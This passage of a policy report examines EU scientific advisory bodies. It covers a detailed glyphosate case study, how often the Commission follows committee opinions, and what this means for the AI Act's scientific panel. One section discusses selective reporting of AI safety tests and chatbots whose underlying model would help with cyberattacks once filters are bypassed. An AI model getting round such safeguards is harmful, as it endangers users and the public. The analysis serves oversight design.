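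Conflicts also depend on the task. A member who once worked for a developer might go easy on its models or be too hard on a competitor's. The Commission must consider possible conflicts when it appoints a rapporteur and contributors, but that check does not cover members who start an alert themselves or vote on one. The AI Office must set up systems to prevent conflicts, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, but the Regulation does not require members to declare their interests again before each vote. EFSA's experts already had to declare theirs before every meeting when the auditors visited. The AI panel could add such a requirement to its rules of procedure.

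The AI panel's rules are better in one respect than those the auditors examined. The Commission sees candidates' declarations before appointing them and can dismiss them later, so it should not be stuck with an unsuitable member as EMA was. But it could also use an overlooked interest as a reason to remove a troublesome member, so clear criteria would protect members as well as the public.

A cooling-off period as long as EFSA's would probably deprive the AI panel of up-to-date knowledge about the most capable models. Companies develop these models and reveal little about how they train and test them, so people who recently worked there know things that outside researchers do not. After two years, much of that knowledge would be out of date. The panel can invite company researchers to a hearing instead, but someone who still works for a developer is unlikely to describe its safety problems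 when the list of participants will be public.

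## A case study of the glyphosate assessments

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup and the most widely used herbicide in the world. Monsanto developed it, and Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. EU bodies have found several times since 2015 that the evidence does not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, while the World Health Organization's cancer agency considers it a probable one. The dispute has led to the release of raw data and internal company emails, and to rival analyses of the same experiments. Outsiders can use this material to examine how a company's evidence affects an expert conclusion, which a count of industry ties cannot show.

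### From the cancer finding to the renewal until 2033

The EU first approved glyphosate in 2002. Germany was the rapporteur for the first renewal, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) drafted the health assessment. In March 2015, when that work was nearly finished, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". It found sufficient evidence of cancer in animals and limited evidence in people, mainly of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system.

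EFSA and the German authorities then reconsidered the cancer evidence. In November 2015 EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to humans, with only Sweden's experts dissenting. It also set a safe daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Christopher Portier, an American biostatistician who had advised IARC's experts, and more than 90 other scientists urged the Commission to disregard EFSA's finding.

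The member states could not agree on a renewal in 2016, so the Commission extended the old approval and waited for an opinion from ECHA. In March 2017 RAC concluded that glyphosate damages eyes and is toxic to aquatic life but does not meet the criteria for a carcinogen. The Commission had hoped to renew the approval for up to 15 years but settled for five. In November 2017, 18 states with just under 66% of the EU's population voted in favour, above the required 65%. Germany had abstained until then, but its agriculture minister decided to vote in favour, against the environment minister's wishes, and this secured the majority.

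The Commission appointed France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden as joint rapporteurs for the second review because it expected a very large dossier (BfR, *Glyphosate*). The manufacturers submitted more than 1,500 studies (Cozier 2023, *Glyphosate renewal*). Sweden, which had dissented in 2015, helped write the draft, which again proposed no cancer classification. RAC agreed with that proposal in May 2022. EFSA used RAC's classification in its own assessment (EFA News, *Glyphosate. EFSA*), so its 2023 conclusion is not a separate confirmation that glyphosate does not cause cancer.

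EFSA's *Glyphosate* reported in July 2023 that the review had found no "critical areas of concern", but that some data were missing. EFA News explains that a concern is critical only if it affects every proposed use of the substance. EFSA found a high long-term risk to wild mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses, which did not count as critical because it did not affect the other 11. In a letter published by PAN Europe, EFSA says that it developed the categories for its conclusions in continuous dialogue with the Commission and the member states. The officials who make the decision therefore helped to define what the scientists' conclusions mean.

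EFSA could not complete three parts of the assessment, according to its factsheet. It did not know whether one impurity in glyphosate can break DNA. It had incomplete data on residues in crops such as carrots and lettuce grown after a treated crop, though it did not expect these residues to exceed safe levels. It also lacked data on how much spray drifts onto aquatic plants.

The Commission proposed to renew the approval for ten years. Member states voted in October and November 2023, but neither vote produced a qualified majority for or against the proposal. France and Germany, which have about a third of the EU's population, abstained both times. EU law allows the Commission to decide alone in that situation, and it adopted the renewal that November. The approval runs until 15 December 2033 (Libnanews, *Roundup*).

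### Why competent scientists disagreed

One common explanation for the disagreement is that IARC assesses hazard, meaning whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while EFSA assesses risk, which also depends on how much of the substance people are exposed to. Hazard and risk can indeed differ. In 2016 a joint expert meeting of the WHO and the UN's food agency could not rule out that very high doses of glyphosate cause cancer in mice, but thought residues in food were unlikely to endanger people.

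However, this explains little of the dispute between IARC and the EU bodies, because EFSA and RAC rejected the hazard finding too. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) finds that the two systems define "limited" and "sufficient" evidence in similar ways. The authors worked at EFSA and BfR, so they were defending their own assessment, but this finding weakens one of the usual defences of it.

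In assessing cancer in animals, IARC and EFSA both relied mainly on studies that manufacturers had paid for. Another explanation for their disagreement, that IARC trusted published science and EFSA trusted the companies, is therefore largely wrong for this evidence. Both bodies needed the manufacturers' studies because there was only one published long-term study of pure glyphosate in rats, which found no significant increase in tumours. IARC, which uses only public information, took two mouse studies and four rat studies from summaries in older regulatory reports. EFSA had the full reports of those studies, along with five more studies that it considered valid.

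The difference in sources was greater for DNA damage, one of the ways a chemical can cause cancer. *Genotoxicity Assays Published since 2016 Shed New Light on the Oncogenic Potential* compares IARC's evidence with that of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which also cleared glyphosate. More than 70% of the tests IARC used, most of them published, had at least one positive result, whereas almost all of the company tests the EPA relied on were negative. Neither set of tests is a neutral sample, because companies have an interest in negative results and journals are more likely to publish studies that find damage.

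The two sets also often tested different things. Farmers spray glyphosate in products that also contain surfactants, soap-like substances that help the weedkiller stick to leaves and enter them. IARC assessed glyphosate and these products together, partly because studies of farmers cannot separate them. The EU assesses the active substance first and leaves most of the assessment of products to national authorities. Some surfactants are more toxic than glyphosate, and in 2016 the EU banned one group of them, POE-tallowamines, from glyphosate products. Tarazona and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers do not reveal the full composition of their products, so outside researchers cannot work out which ingredient causes an effect.

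If a formulation harms farmers, IARC's method is more likely to detect the harm, while the EU's is better at identifying which ingredient to ban. But the EU's approach leaves a gap in the evidence on formulations, because the long-term cancer studies that companies must supply test only the active substance.

IARC and EFSA also interpreted the human studies differently. Case-control studies, which compare past pesticide use in people with and without lymphoma, had found a link between glyphosate and the disease. But patients who suspect a pesticide may remember using it better than healthy people do. Cohort studies, which avoid this problem by recording exposure before participants fall ill, had not confirmed the link. IARC classed the evidence as limited, meaning that it considered a causal link credible but could not rule out chance or bias. Most of the experts at EFSA's meeting thought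 the evidence was weaker than that.

Later research has not settled whether glyphosate causes cancer. In 2018 Andreotti and colleagues found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma among about 54,000 American pesticide users. A year later Zhang and colleagues pooled that cohort with five case-control studies and estimated a 41% higher risk of the disease, using the most exposed group in each study.

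### One mouse study and three tests

The statistical dispute is easiest to follow in a 1997 company study by Sugimoto, in which mice ate glyphosate for 18 months. Four groups of 50 male mice received 0, 165, 838 or 4,348 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Two mice on the highest dose developed kidney adenomas, which are benign tumours, and none of the other 150 did.

A pairwise test compares only the highest-dose group with the untreated group. If glyphosate had no effect, the two tumours were equally likely to occur in any of these 100 mice. The probability that both would be in the treated group is 50/100 × 49/99, or about 0.25. Scientists usually call a result statistically significant if this probability is 0.05 or less, so chance can easily explain this one.

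A trend test uses all four groups to check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. Both tumours occurred at the highest dose, which is the strongest trend two tumours can produce. The probability of this happening by chance is 50/200 × 49/199, or about 0.062, which is much lower than 0.25 but just above the threshold.

Neither calculation accounts for the rarity of kidney tumours in this strain of mice. Portier (2020), in *A comprehensive analysis of the animal carcinogenicity data for glyphosate*, added data from untreated mice in other experiments (historical controls). This reduced the probability to 0.009, which made the same two tumours a significant finding.

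Historical controls can also make a finding look weaker. The male mice in the study had malignant lymphomas as well, in 2, 2, 0 and 6 animals from the lowest dose to the highest. The probabilities in the table are one-sided, so they cover only increases in tumours.

| Test | Kidney adenomas (0, 0, 0, 2) | Malignant lymphomas (2, 2, 0, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, highest dose against none | 0.25 | 0.13 |
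| Trend across all four groups | 0.062 | 0.016 |
| Historical controls | 0.009 | 12% at the highest dose, within the range for untreated mice |

The trend in lymphomas is significant in this experiment alone. But the German assessors noted that between about 4% and 19% of the untreated mice in the laboratory's other experiments had lymphomas. By that standard, 12% was unremarkable. Critics replied that the best comparison is with untreated mice in the same experiment, because diet, housing and the pathologist's judgement vary between experiments. Only 4% of those mice had lymphomas.

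The EU assessors also argued that the highest dose was extreme, since a person weighing 60 kilograms would have to swallow about 260 grams of glyphosate a day to match it. Their other argument was that the results were inconsistent across studies. Portier pooled the lymphoma data from four studies of male mice of this strain and found no significant trend (p = 0.093). The trend was highly significant in the two 18-month studies (p = 0.005) but absent in the two 24-month studies (p = 0.686), although the mice in those had been exposed for longer. Older mice often develop lymphomas anyway, which could hide an effect.

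Portier reanalysed 13 studies in mice and rats and counted 37 significant tumour findings. Testing many tumour types produces some significant findings by chance, about one in every 20 tests at the usual threshold if the chemical has no effect. According to a summary by Japan's agriculture ministry, MAFF, Crump and colleagues reanalysed ten rodent studies in 2020 with a method that corrects for this and found no strong evidence that glyphosate causes cancer in animals. Portier would answer that chance should not repeatedly produce the same tumours in the same strain and sex, as happened with skin tumours in three studies of male rats.

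Portier has also been a paid expert for people suing Monsanto, and industry has funded much of the work on the other side. But readers can check the calculations themselves, which is a good reason to publish the tumour counts. They would still have to choose whether to compare the treated mice with untreated mice from the same experiment or from earlier ones, and that choice affects the result more than any error in arithmetic.

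### Copied text, ghostwriting and missing studies

Critics have also accused the assessors of relying too heavily on the manufacturers. The charges differ in how well they are supported and in how much they could have affected the result.

The first concerns the German draft. Stefan Weber, an Austrian plagiarism specialist, and Helmut Burtscher, a biochemist at the campaign group Global 2000, compared it with the manufacturers' application. In a January 2019 report for a group of members of the European Parliament, they said that about half of the text in the chapters assessing published studies on health risks was plagiarised from the application. These chapters included the companies' reasons for calling individual studies unreliable. They also said that BfR had copied Monsanto's explanation of how the company evaluated the literature and presented it as BfR's own method.

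BfR replied that assessors normally reuse passages from an application if they have checked them and agree with them, and that it had reviewed the original studies and added its own comments. EFSA also defended the practice, saying that such a report has to present the company's summaries and that experts from other countries had then examined the draft.

This defence is reasonable for a copied description of an experiment, since rewording it would not make it more accurate, but it is much weaker for a copied judgement. If BfR calls a study unreliable in exactly the company's words, the judgement may still be right, but readers cannot tell whether BfR's scientists reached it themselves or accepted the company's view without question.

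The ghostwriting charge rests on Monsanto's internal documents, which American courts released during lawsuits over Roundup. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review that found that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In February 2015 a Monsanto employee suggested the company could save money on a new paper by writing it and having outside experts "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that this was how Monsanto had handled the 2000 review, according to California Insider's *Journal Retracts Paper Often Cited in Saying Roundup Ingredient Glyphosate Is Safe*. Monsanto denied ghostwriting the review and said the paper had acknowledged the help of company scientists.

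The journal retracted the review in December 2025, eight years after the emails became public, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Nestle (2026) reports that the grounds included possible undisclosed payments from Monsanto and doubts about which parts its employees had written. Other toxicologists, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), argue in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse its decision. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that by June 2026 a publisher was investigating two more papers on glyphosate, whose authors deny ghostwriting.

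EFSA had examined the matter in 2017. It said that the papers were two reviews among about 700 references on health effects, and that its experts had relied on the original studies. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reports that the EPA gave a similar answer after the retraction, saying that its new assessment would not use the review. The evidence of ghostwriting is strong, but there is little sign that it changed the EU's conclusion. The ghostwriting probably had more influence on doctors, journalists and other scientists, who could not see the company studies and had to rely on published reviews.

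Monsanto also commissioned reviews openly. Four of them appeared in one journal before IARC's meeting, according to *McClellan Roger Exhibit 33* (2020), a court document. In one, Greim, Saltmiras and colleagues summarised the companies' own cancer studies and released detailed tumour data with the paper. Industry sponsored the paper to defend glyphosate, but Portier, a critic, later used material from it in his reanalysis.

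The third charge is that companies held back unfavourable studies. In 2022 Axel Mie and Christina Rudén of Stockholm University described a 2001 rat study of glyphosate-trimesium, a salt of glyphosate no longer on the EU market. The study had found effects on the behaviour of the rats' offspring, and the manufacturer had given it to the US authorities but not to those in the EU. The companies argued that the salt was a different substance from the glyphosate under review. EFSA finished its second review after the study had come to light and still found no critical concern.

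The omission concerned brain development rather than cancer, so it does not explain the disagreement with IARC. It may still be the most serious of the three charges for the system as a whole, because assessors can reread a copied passage or ignore a ghostwritten review, but they cannot weigh a study they do not know exists.

The European Parliament set up a special committee on pesticide approvals in 2018, partly because of these charges, and adopted the committee's report in January 2019 by 526 votes to 66. In the report, Parliament did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer, but it asked for a systematic review of all the cancer studies. It criticised the lack of public access to company studies and the rule that lets applicants choose their rapporteur. It also wanted rapporteurs to search the scientific literature themselves, because a company that selects and summarises the publications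 can influence the assessment before it begins.

### Opening the company files

EU law makes the company pay for the studies, which spares taxpayers the cost and ensures that every product faces the same tests. Laboratories must follow good laboratory practice, a system of record-keeping and inspections that makes it hard to invent results. These rules do not stop a company from choosing a laboratory it likes, repeating a study with an awkward result or describing the findings favourably, so someone without a stake in the outcome needs to see the data.

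Two judgments of the EU's General Court made that easier in March 2019. Anthony Tweedale, a researcher and campaigner, had asked EFSA for two unpublished toxicity studies behind EFSA's limit on daily intake. Heidi Hautala and three other Green members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had asked for parts of the cancer studies. EFSA refused Tweedale. It gave the MEPs some data but withheld the methods and discussion sections, arguing that disclosure would harm the companies' commercial interests.

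The court annulled both refusals. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, even when doing so harms a company. EFSA argued that the studies concerned toxicity, not emissions. The court replied that farmers release glyphosate into the environment when they use it, and that the public is entitled to know the effects of such releases as well as their amount.

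Each judgment applied only to particular documents that someone had requested. The 2019 regulation that lengthened EFSA panel members' terms also made disclosure routine for applications submitted since March 2021. It followed a petition against glyphosate with more than a million signatures. EFSA now publishes the studies with the non-confidential part of the dossier, early enough for outsiders' comments to affect the result.

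The regulation also created the register of planned studies that rapporteurs check each dossier against. If an application omits a registered study without good reason, or includes an unregistered one, EFSA can treat the application as invalid or delay it. In exceptional cases, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own studies to verify disputed evidence.

The register covers only new studies, so it would not have revealed the 2001 rat study. The manufacturers applied for the latest glyphosate renewal too early for the new rules to apply, so the register's first full test on glyphosate would be an application to renew the approval after 2033. The register also cannot prevent a company from designing a study that is unlikely to find a problem.

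### New studies and unfinished lawsuits

The scientific dispute has continued since the renewal. In 2025 researchers reported that rats exposed to glyphosate from before birth developed more benign and malignant tumours of several kinds, including at the daily dose that the EU considers safe for people. If other laboratories confirm the finding, the EU's argument that tumours in rodents appear only at extreme doses will be much weaker.

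In November 2026 scientists at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) released three reviews of existing research. *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (Gillam, 2026) reported that the reviews found a positive association between glyphosate products and cancers of the blood and lymphatic system. They also found strong evidence in animals but some inconsistency in human studies, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026).

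The reviews contain no new experiments and have not yet passed peer review. NIEHS's *Protocol Development* explains that the team planned to rate the strength of the evidence formally but dropped that step. NIEHS states that the US health department asked for the work, and the department's head, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has campaigned against glyphosate for years. Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, argues that the data in the reviews do not support much of a link. Both sides now face suspicion over who commissioned their research. Few critics of Monsanto's studies would accept Kennedy's hostility to glyphosate as proof that the government's reviews are wrong, and a company's interest in the result should not be taken as proof that its research is wrong either.

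American courts have not settled whether glyphosate causes cancer either, and two decisions in 2026 made no finding on the question. Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?* reports that the US Supreme Court ruled seven to two in June that users cannot sue Bayer under state law over a missing cancer warning. In November a Missouri court approved a settlement of up to $7.25 billion for Roundup users with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, in which Monsanto admits no fault.

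Campaigners have had mixed results in the EU courts. In November 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission may not extend pesticide approvals automatically when a review is late. The Commission must first check whether the manufacturer caused the delay, according to Aurelia Stiftung, the German foundation that won the case. Aurelia Stiftung's *Glyphosat* (2026) reports that the foundation sued again in September 2026 because the Commission had not carried out the ruling. The glyphosate extension at issue had already ended in 2023, when a ten-year renewal replaced it.

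Challenges to that renewal have not succeeded so far. On 4 November 2026 the General Court rejected a case by the campaign group Antidote Europe, which had sued after the Commission refused its request to reconsider the renewal. The court examined only that refusal, based on the arguments and evidence in the group's request, as European Law Blog's *A Toxic Relationship?* explains. A separate case by French campaigners had a six-hour hearing in April 2026 but no judgment by the end of October, according to one of them in Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026).

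Reviews may become rarer. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to give most pesticide ingredients approvals without an end date. *«La parole des scientifiques est bafouée»* (Moreau, 2026) reports that the member states agreed on their own position on 30 September 2026, which would extend many approvals by several years. The European Parliament must also agree. Much of what the public knows about glyphosate came out because an expiry date forced the companies to submit new studies and governments to vote. The Commission can reopen an approval at any time if new evidence appears, but someone would first have to persuade it to do so.

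### What one case can prove

The glyphosate case shows that an EU rapporteur can copy a company's judgements into an official assessment, and that a company can leave a study out of its dossier for years, but it cannot show how often either happens. Campaigners, journalists and lawyers have examined glyphosate more closely than any other pesticide, so the absence of similar discoveries about other substances may only mean that nobody has looked for them.

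It also does not prove that the EU's conclusion was wrong. RAC, four rapporteurs and regulators outside Europe reached similar conclusions, but they used many of the same company studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If glyphosate does turn out to cause lymphoma, the EU's mistake could have come from industry influence, the decision to test pure glyphosate or the use of too few test animals.

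A comparison across many substances is a better test for general bias than a single case. Tarazona and colleagues found 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had assessed for cancer. The classifications matched for about half. Of the others, the EU was stricter on 14 and IARC on 11 (the published figures add up to 54, not 53). This suggests that the EU does not routinely clear pesticides that IARC links to cancer. But IARC had assessed eight of those 11 recently, so the two may be diverging, or the EU may not yet have taken newer evidence into account.

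### When AI developers test their own models

The AI panel will depend on company evidence too. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The developers choose most of the tests and write the reports. The code of practice asks them to bring in outside evaluators as well, with some exceptions.

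Missing studies would be harder to detect for AI than they now are for pesticides, because the AI Act has no register of planned tests. A developer could test a safeguard in five ways and report only the two that went well. Developers run thousands of tests while building a model, so registering every one would be impractical. They could register the few that their safety claims depend on, and state beforehand which result would count as a failure.

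Small samples should be less of a problem in AI testing. A mouse study takes up to two years and has about 50 animals in each group, whereas a tester can send a model the same dangerous request thousands of times. If a model refuses 50 out of 50 requests, its true failure rate could still be almost 6%. If it refuses all of 5,000, the rate is probably below 0.06%. However, testers would still know little about how the model responds to a method of attack that nobody tried.

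The argument over formulations also has a close parallel in AI, since a chatbot combines a model with filters much as Roundup combines glyphosate with surfactants. Filters are supposed to make a model safer, however, whereas surfactants can make a weedkiller more toxic. A developer could truthfully report that its chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack, even though the model would help anyone who got past the filters. The panel would need results for the whole product, to judge the danger in normal use, and for the model without filters, to judge what could happen if someone stole it.

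Disclosure will be harder to win in court. The Tweedale and Hautala judgments depended on a rule about emissions into the environment, which would not normally cover tests of an AI model. The panel's own access is limited too. If the rapporteur and contributors repeat a developer's judgements in their report, the other members will not be able to check them, just as readers of the German draft could not tell who had judged a study unreliable. The panel could reduce this risk by marking every passage that comes from a developer and recording what the rapporteur did to verify it.

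The AI panel could do better than the pesticide assessors at independent testing. EFSA has no laboratory of its own, and repeating one cancer study would delay a decision by two years or more. The AI Office can request access to a model and appoint panel members to evaluate it, and many tests take only days or weeks. The Office could therefore repeat a developer's most important tests before deciding how to respond to an alert.

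## How often the Commission followed committee opinions

After EFSA found no critical concern about glyphosate in 2023, the Commission renewed the approval even though the member states could not agree. The Commission's decisions on medicines and genetically modified (GM) foods have also nearly always matched the scientific advice. Its record on industrial chemicals is more mixed, mainly because many opinions have waited years for a decision. The available tallies cover different periods and define "following" an opinion in different ways, so their percentages cannot be compared directly.

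### Medicines

The best-known count is Gehring and Krapohl's, in *Supranational regulatory agencies between independence and control* (2007). They studied the EU's central procedure for authorising medicines, which began operating in 1995. They counted the Commission as following a committee's opinion if the decision it proposed to the member states did not deviate from that opinion. None of the Commission's proposals up to May 2001 deviated, and the researchers knew of no later case.

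The member states hardly intervened either. Of 262 authorisation decisions, their representatives let 253 through by written procedure, in which a draft passed unless a government objected within 30 days. They dealt with the other nine at meetings and rejected none.

Gehring and Krapohl attribute this largely to how hard it was to disagree with EMA. An average application was about 250,000 pages long, and neither the Commission nor the member states' committee had its own scientific staff to check EMA's work. If the Commission doubted the science, it had to send the opinion back to EMA rather than rewrite it. A government that objected would often have had to contradict its own medicines authority, whose staff had helped to write the opinion.

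Two recent cases show what happens when the Commission sends an opinion back. The first concerned Translarna, a medicine for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a rare genetic disease that gradually destroys the muscles. The EU authorised it in 2014 on condition that its maker, PTC Therapeutics, supplied more evidence. A later trial included 185 patients whose walking was already in decline, the group the CHMP had expected to benefit most (EMA, 2024). After 18 months, the distance they could walk in six minutes had fallen by about 82 metres with Translarna and 90 metres with a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.36).

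PTC also compared patients in two registries. Patients who took Translarna lost the ability to walk about 3.5 years later than untreated patients. But the data on untreated patients came from 2006 to 2016 and the data on treated patients from 2015 to 2022, and care had improved over that time. The CHMP recommended against renewing the authorisation in September 2023, and again in January 2024 after PTC asked it to re-examine the evidence.

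In May 2024 the Commission asked the committee to review its opinion, taking into account patient data that had since come to the Commission's attention. Citeline's *European Commission Dangles Conditional Approval Reprieve For PTC Therapeutics’ Translarna* calls this a "very rare" move. It reports that scientific questions from member states' experts and a recent court ruling on impartiality in drug approvals both played a part. The CHMP reached the same conclusion in June 2024 (EMA, 2024), and PTC asked for another re-examination. EMA's *Translarna* reports that the committee did not change its mind.

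The Commission adopted the CHMP's January 2024 negative opinion in March 2025, 14 months later. Translarna remained authorised during that time. It earned PTC $339.9 million in 2024, though not necessarily all in the EU, according to Fidelity's *European Commission Declines To Renew Marketing Authorization Of Translarna Duchenne Muscular Disorder*. Individual countries could still allow its use under exceptions in EU medicines law.

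The second case concerned lecanemab, which slows the progression of early Alzheimer's disease but can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. In November 2024 the CHMP recommended authorising it for patients with at most one copy of the ApoE4 gene variant. The Commission later asked whether new safety information meant the opinion needed updating, and whether the instructions for limiting the risks were clear enough. The committee replied in February 2025 that no update was needed, according to EMA's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation)* (2024). In a letter urging the Commission to act, Alzheimer Europe (2025), a federation of patients' associations, pointed out that the committee had adopted the original opinion by a majority but reaffirmed it by consensus.

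The member states then failed to agree. Alzheimer's Disease International's *European Commission appeals board unable to reach verdict on lecanemab* (2025) reports that their standing committee reached no qualified majority for or against the draft on 21 March, and that the Appeal Committee, to which the Commission can take a deadlocked draft, did not reach one either. The decision therefore went back to the Commission, which could still adopt or reject the draft, according to Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee “no opinion” on lecanemab* (2025). Eisai and Biogen's *Leqembi (lecanemab) is the first medicine that slows progression* (2025) announced that the Commission had authorised the medicine in April. This was five months after the opinion, whereas EMA gives 67 days as the normal time.

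Both cases would count as agreement in a tally like Gehring and Krapohl's. The CHMP kept to its position each time, which is some evidence of its independence. But if it had given way, the Commission would have followed the revised opinion, and the tally would have been the same. A better count would compare the decision with the first opinion the Commission received, and record how often the Commission asked the committee to reconsider.

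When new safety data appear after an opinion, the Commission has good reason to ask the committee about them, because the committee can judge them better than Commission officials can. Returning an opinion to the committee is therefore not necessarily a sign of pressure.

### GM foods

GM foods are a harder test of whether the Commission follows scientific advice, because many governments oppose them. *Commission authorises 17 GMOs* (2015), a copy of a Commission announcement, lists ten new authorisations for food and feed, seven renewals, and permission to import two GM cut flowers. EFSA had assessed all of them favourably, and the member states had deadlocked on each in both the standing committee and the Appeal Committee.

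The same sequence led to seven new authorisations and three renewals in August 2021 (European Commission, *Commission Daily News*, 2021). It happened again with GM maize in October 2023 (EU Reporter, 2023) and July 2024 (European Commission, *Genetically modified organisms*, 2024).

The 2015 and 2021 batches alone include 27 authorisations for food and feed, all in line with EFSA's advice. They show a consistent practice but not the rate at which the Commission followed EFSA's opinions, because announcements of authorisations omit applications that the Commission refused or left pending. The Commission had also held back the 2015 decisions for months during a review, so a count taken the day before the announcement would have found all 17 favourable opinions still waiting for a decision.

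A vote can end in deadlock even when most member states oppose a product. In one Appeal Committee vote reported by Greens/EFA, a political group in the European Parliament, 12 member states supported a GM cotton, 15 opposed it and one abstained. The opponents made up 54% of the 28 states at the time, but to reject the cotton they needed 55% of the states, representing 65% of the EU's population.

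In 2021 the Commission claimed a legal duty to authorise the crops "in line with the scientific advice received". In 2024 it claimed only that it was legally obliged to make a decision. The 2024 claim seems closer to the law on GM food, which allows the Commission to depart from EFSA's opinion if it explains why. Following EFSA is therefore partly a choice. It is also convenient, because it gives the Commission a scientific reason for a decision that many governments did not want to make.

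### Chemicals

RAC and SEAC advise on restrictions and on authorisations, in which a company asks permission to keep using a substance listed as particularly dangerous. In both procedures, the Commission has three months after receiving their opinions to draft a decision for the REACH Committee.

The European Ombudsman asked the Commission how long it had taken. The figures in the table come from the Commission's *Reply by the Commission to the European Ombudsman's Own initiative inquiry* and cover the period from the start of REACH to 30 November 2023. The last row covers additions to the list itself, which start with a recommendation by ECHA.

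| Procedure | Sample | Average months to a draft | Five fastest | Five slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisations | 228 applications | 14.5 | 2.9 | 34.7 |
| Restrictions | 30 restrictions | 9.9 | 3 | 24.9 |
| Additions to the list | 10 recommendations | 14.9 | 10 | 21 |

These averages probably understate the delays, because the samples include only files that had already reached the REACH Committee. An opinion that had waited four years without a draft would not appear in them.

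The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* found that some final decisions on authorisation came up to 54 months after the committees' opinions. In the meantime, a company that applied on time can usually keep using the substance without any conditions the Commission may later impose. In 2025 the Ombudsman's *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* concluded that the systematic failure to meet the three-month limit was maladministration.

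The Commission blamed a surge in applications, disagreements among member states and the need to reassess pending files after court judgments. Applications did surge, and the Commission went from adopting 10 to 20 authorisation decisions a year at first to preparing more than 90 in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions*. The Commission also said that two of its departments had to agree on each draft, but the Ombudsman was less sympathetic to this explanation because the Commission can change how it organises its own work.

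The Commission seems to follow the committees closely on the content of authorisations. Under its internal guidelines, officials should do so in principle, although it told the Ombudsman that it does not simply "copy-paste" the committees' opinions. In the same reply, it mentioned seven files, mostly on medical or pharmaceutical uses, in which it considered safety measures recommended by ECHA "very burdensome and disproportionate" and replaced them with a requirement that the companies use less of the substance.

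The seven departures are about 3% of the 210 applications on which the Commission had published decisions. The true share may be higher, because the Commission listed these seven in answer to a different question, about when it had sought extra information from companies. The companies got their authorisations in all seven cases, so a count of grants and refusals would miss these departures.

The Commission has weakened at least one restriction more openly. RAC and SEAC supported a broad restriction, with exemptions, on PFHxA, a long-lasting PFAS compound. Hermann, Duguy and colleagues (2026) write in *Restrictions Roadblock report* that the Commission dropped the proposed limit on manufacturing it and confined the restriction to consumer uses. They work for ClientEarth and the European Environmental Bureau, environmental groups that campaign for stricter chemical rules. They accuse the Commission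 in one passage of giving no explanation for the change, but in another only of not publishing one.

### One set of opinions, four rates

Hermann and colleagues checked the progress of 22 restrictions that the Commission had planned in 2022. By April 2026, the committees had finished their opinions on 12 of the 14 that were already under way when the plan appeared. Of those 12, five had become law, six were still pending, and one, on chemicals in babies' nappies, had ended without a restriction. The nappies proposal is left out here because ending a proposal may follow or go against the committees' advice, depending on whether they supported the restriction.

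The other 11 files give very different results depending on the definition of following an opinion.

| What counts as following the opinion | Files followed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction became law in some form; pending files left out | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| It became law without being weakened; pending files left out | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| It became law without being weakened; pending files count as departures | 4 of 11 | 36% |
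| The Commission produced a draft within three months | 0 of 11 | 0% |

The second and third rates are calculated with PFHxA as the only weakened restriction of the five. The Commission may have changed details of the others too, in which case both rates would be lower.

The third rate makes the Commission look worse than it should, because the member states share responsibility for some of the pending files. For example, the Commission took 26 months to produce a draft restriction on lead in ammunition and fishing tackle, which it completed in February 2025. More than a year later the restriction was still not law, and Hermann and colleagues describe lengthy discussions among member states. The public cannot easily work out who caused a delay like this, because the REACH Committee's deliberations are confidential and the Commission has refused to disclose how individual countries voted.

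The Commission's five fastest restrictions since the start of REACH took three months on average, so the zero in the last row does not mean that the limit is impossible to meet. Hermann and colleagues nevertheless call the limit "a myth" that nobody has ever met.

Delay also causes harm that a rate of agreement does not measure. Official estimates are that shooting and fishing disperse about 44,000 tonnes of lead in the environment each year. The Commission's draft was 23 months late, so Hermann and colleagues attribute about 84,000 tonnes of lead pollution to the delay. This figure is probably too high, since member states would still have had to agree and hunters would normally have had time to switch to other ammunition, but the delay clearly still did substantial harm.

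### Why agreement does not prove constraint

An opinion constrains the Commission only if it changes what the Commission does. Ossege's *European Regulatory Agencies in EU Decision-Making*, a comparative study of EMA, EFSA and ECHA, treats an agency's influence on policy separately from its autonomy from outside pressure. The distinction matters because the Commission would agree with every opinion from a committee that always told it what it wanted to hear.

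The Commission could agree with the committees at a high rate even if it ignored their opinions. It told the Ombudsman that almost all the committees' opinions on applications for authorisation had been positive. If 95 out of 100 opinions were positive and the Commission granted every application without reading them, it would still agree with the committees 95% of the time. The five applications with negative opinions would be the ones to check for whether the Commission follows the committees' advice.

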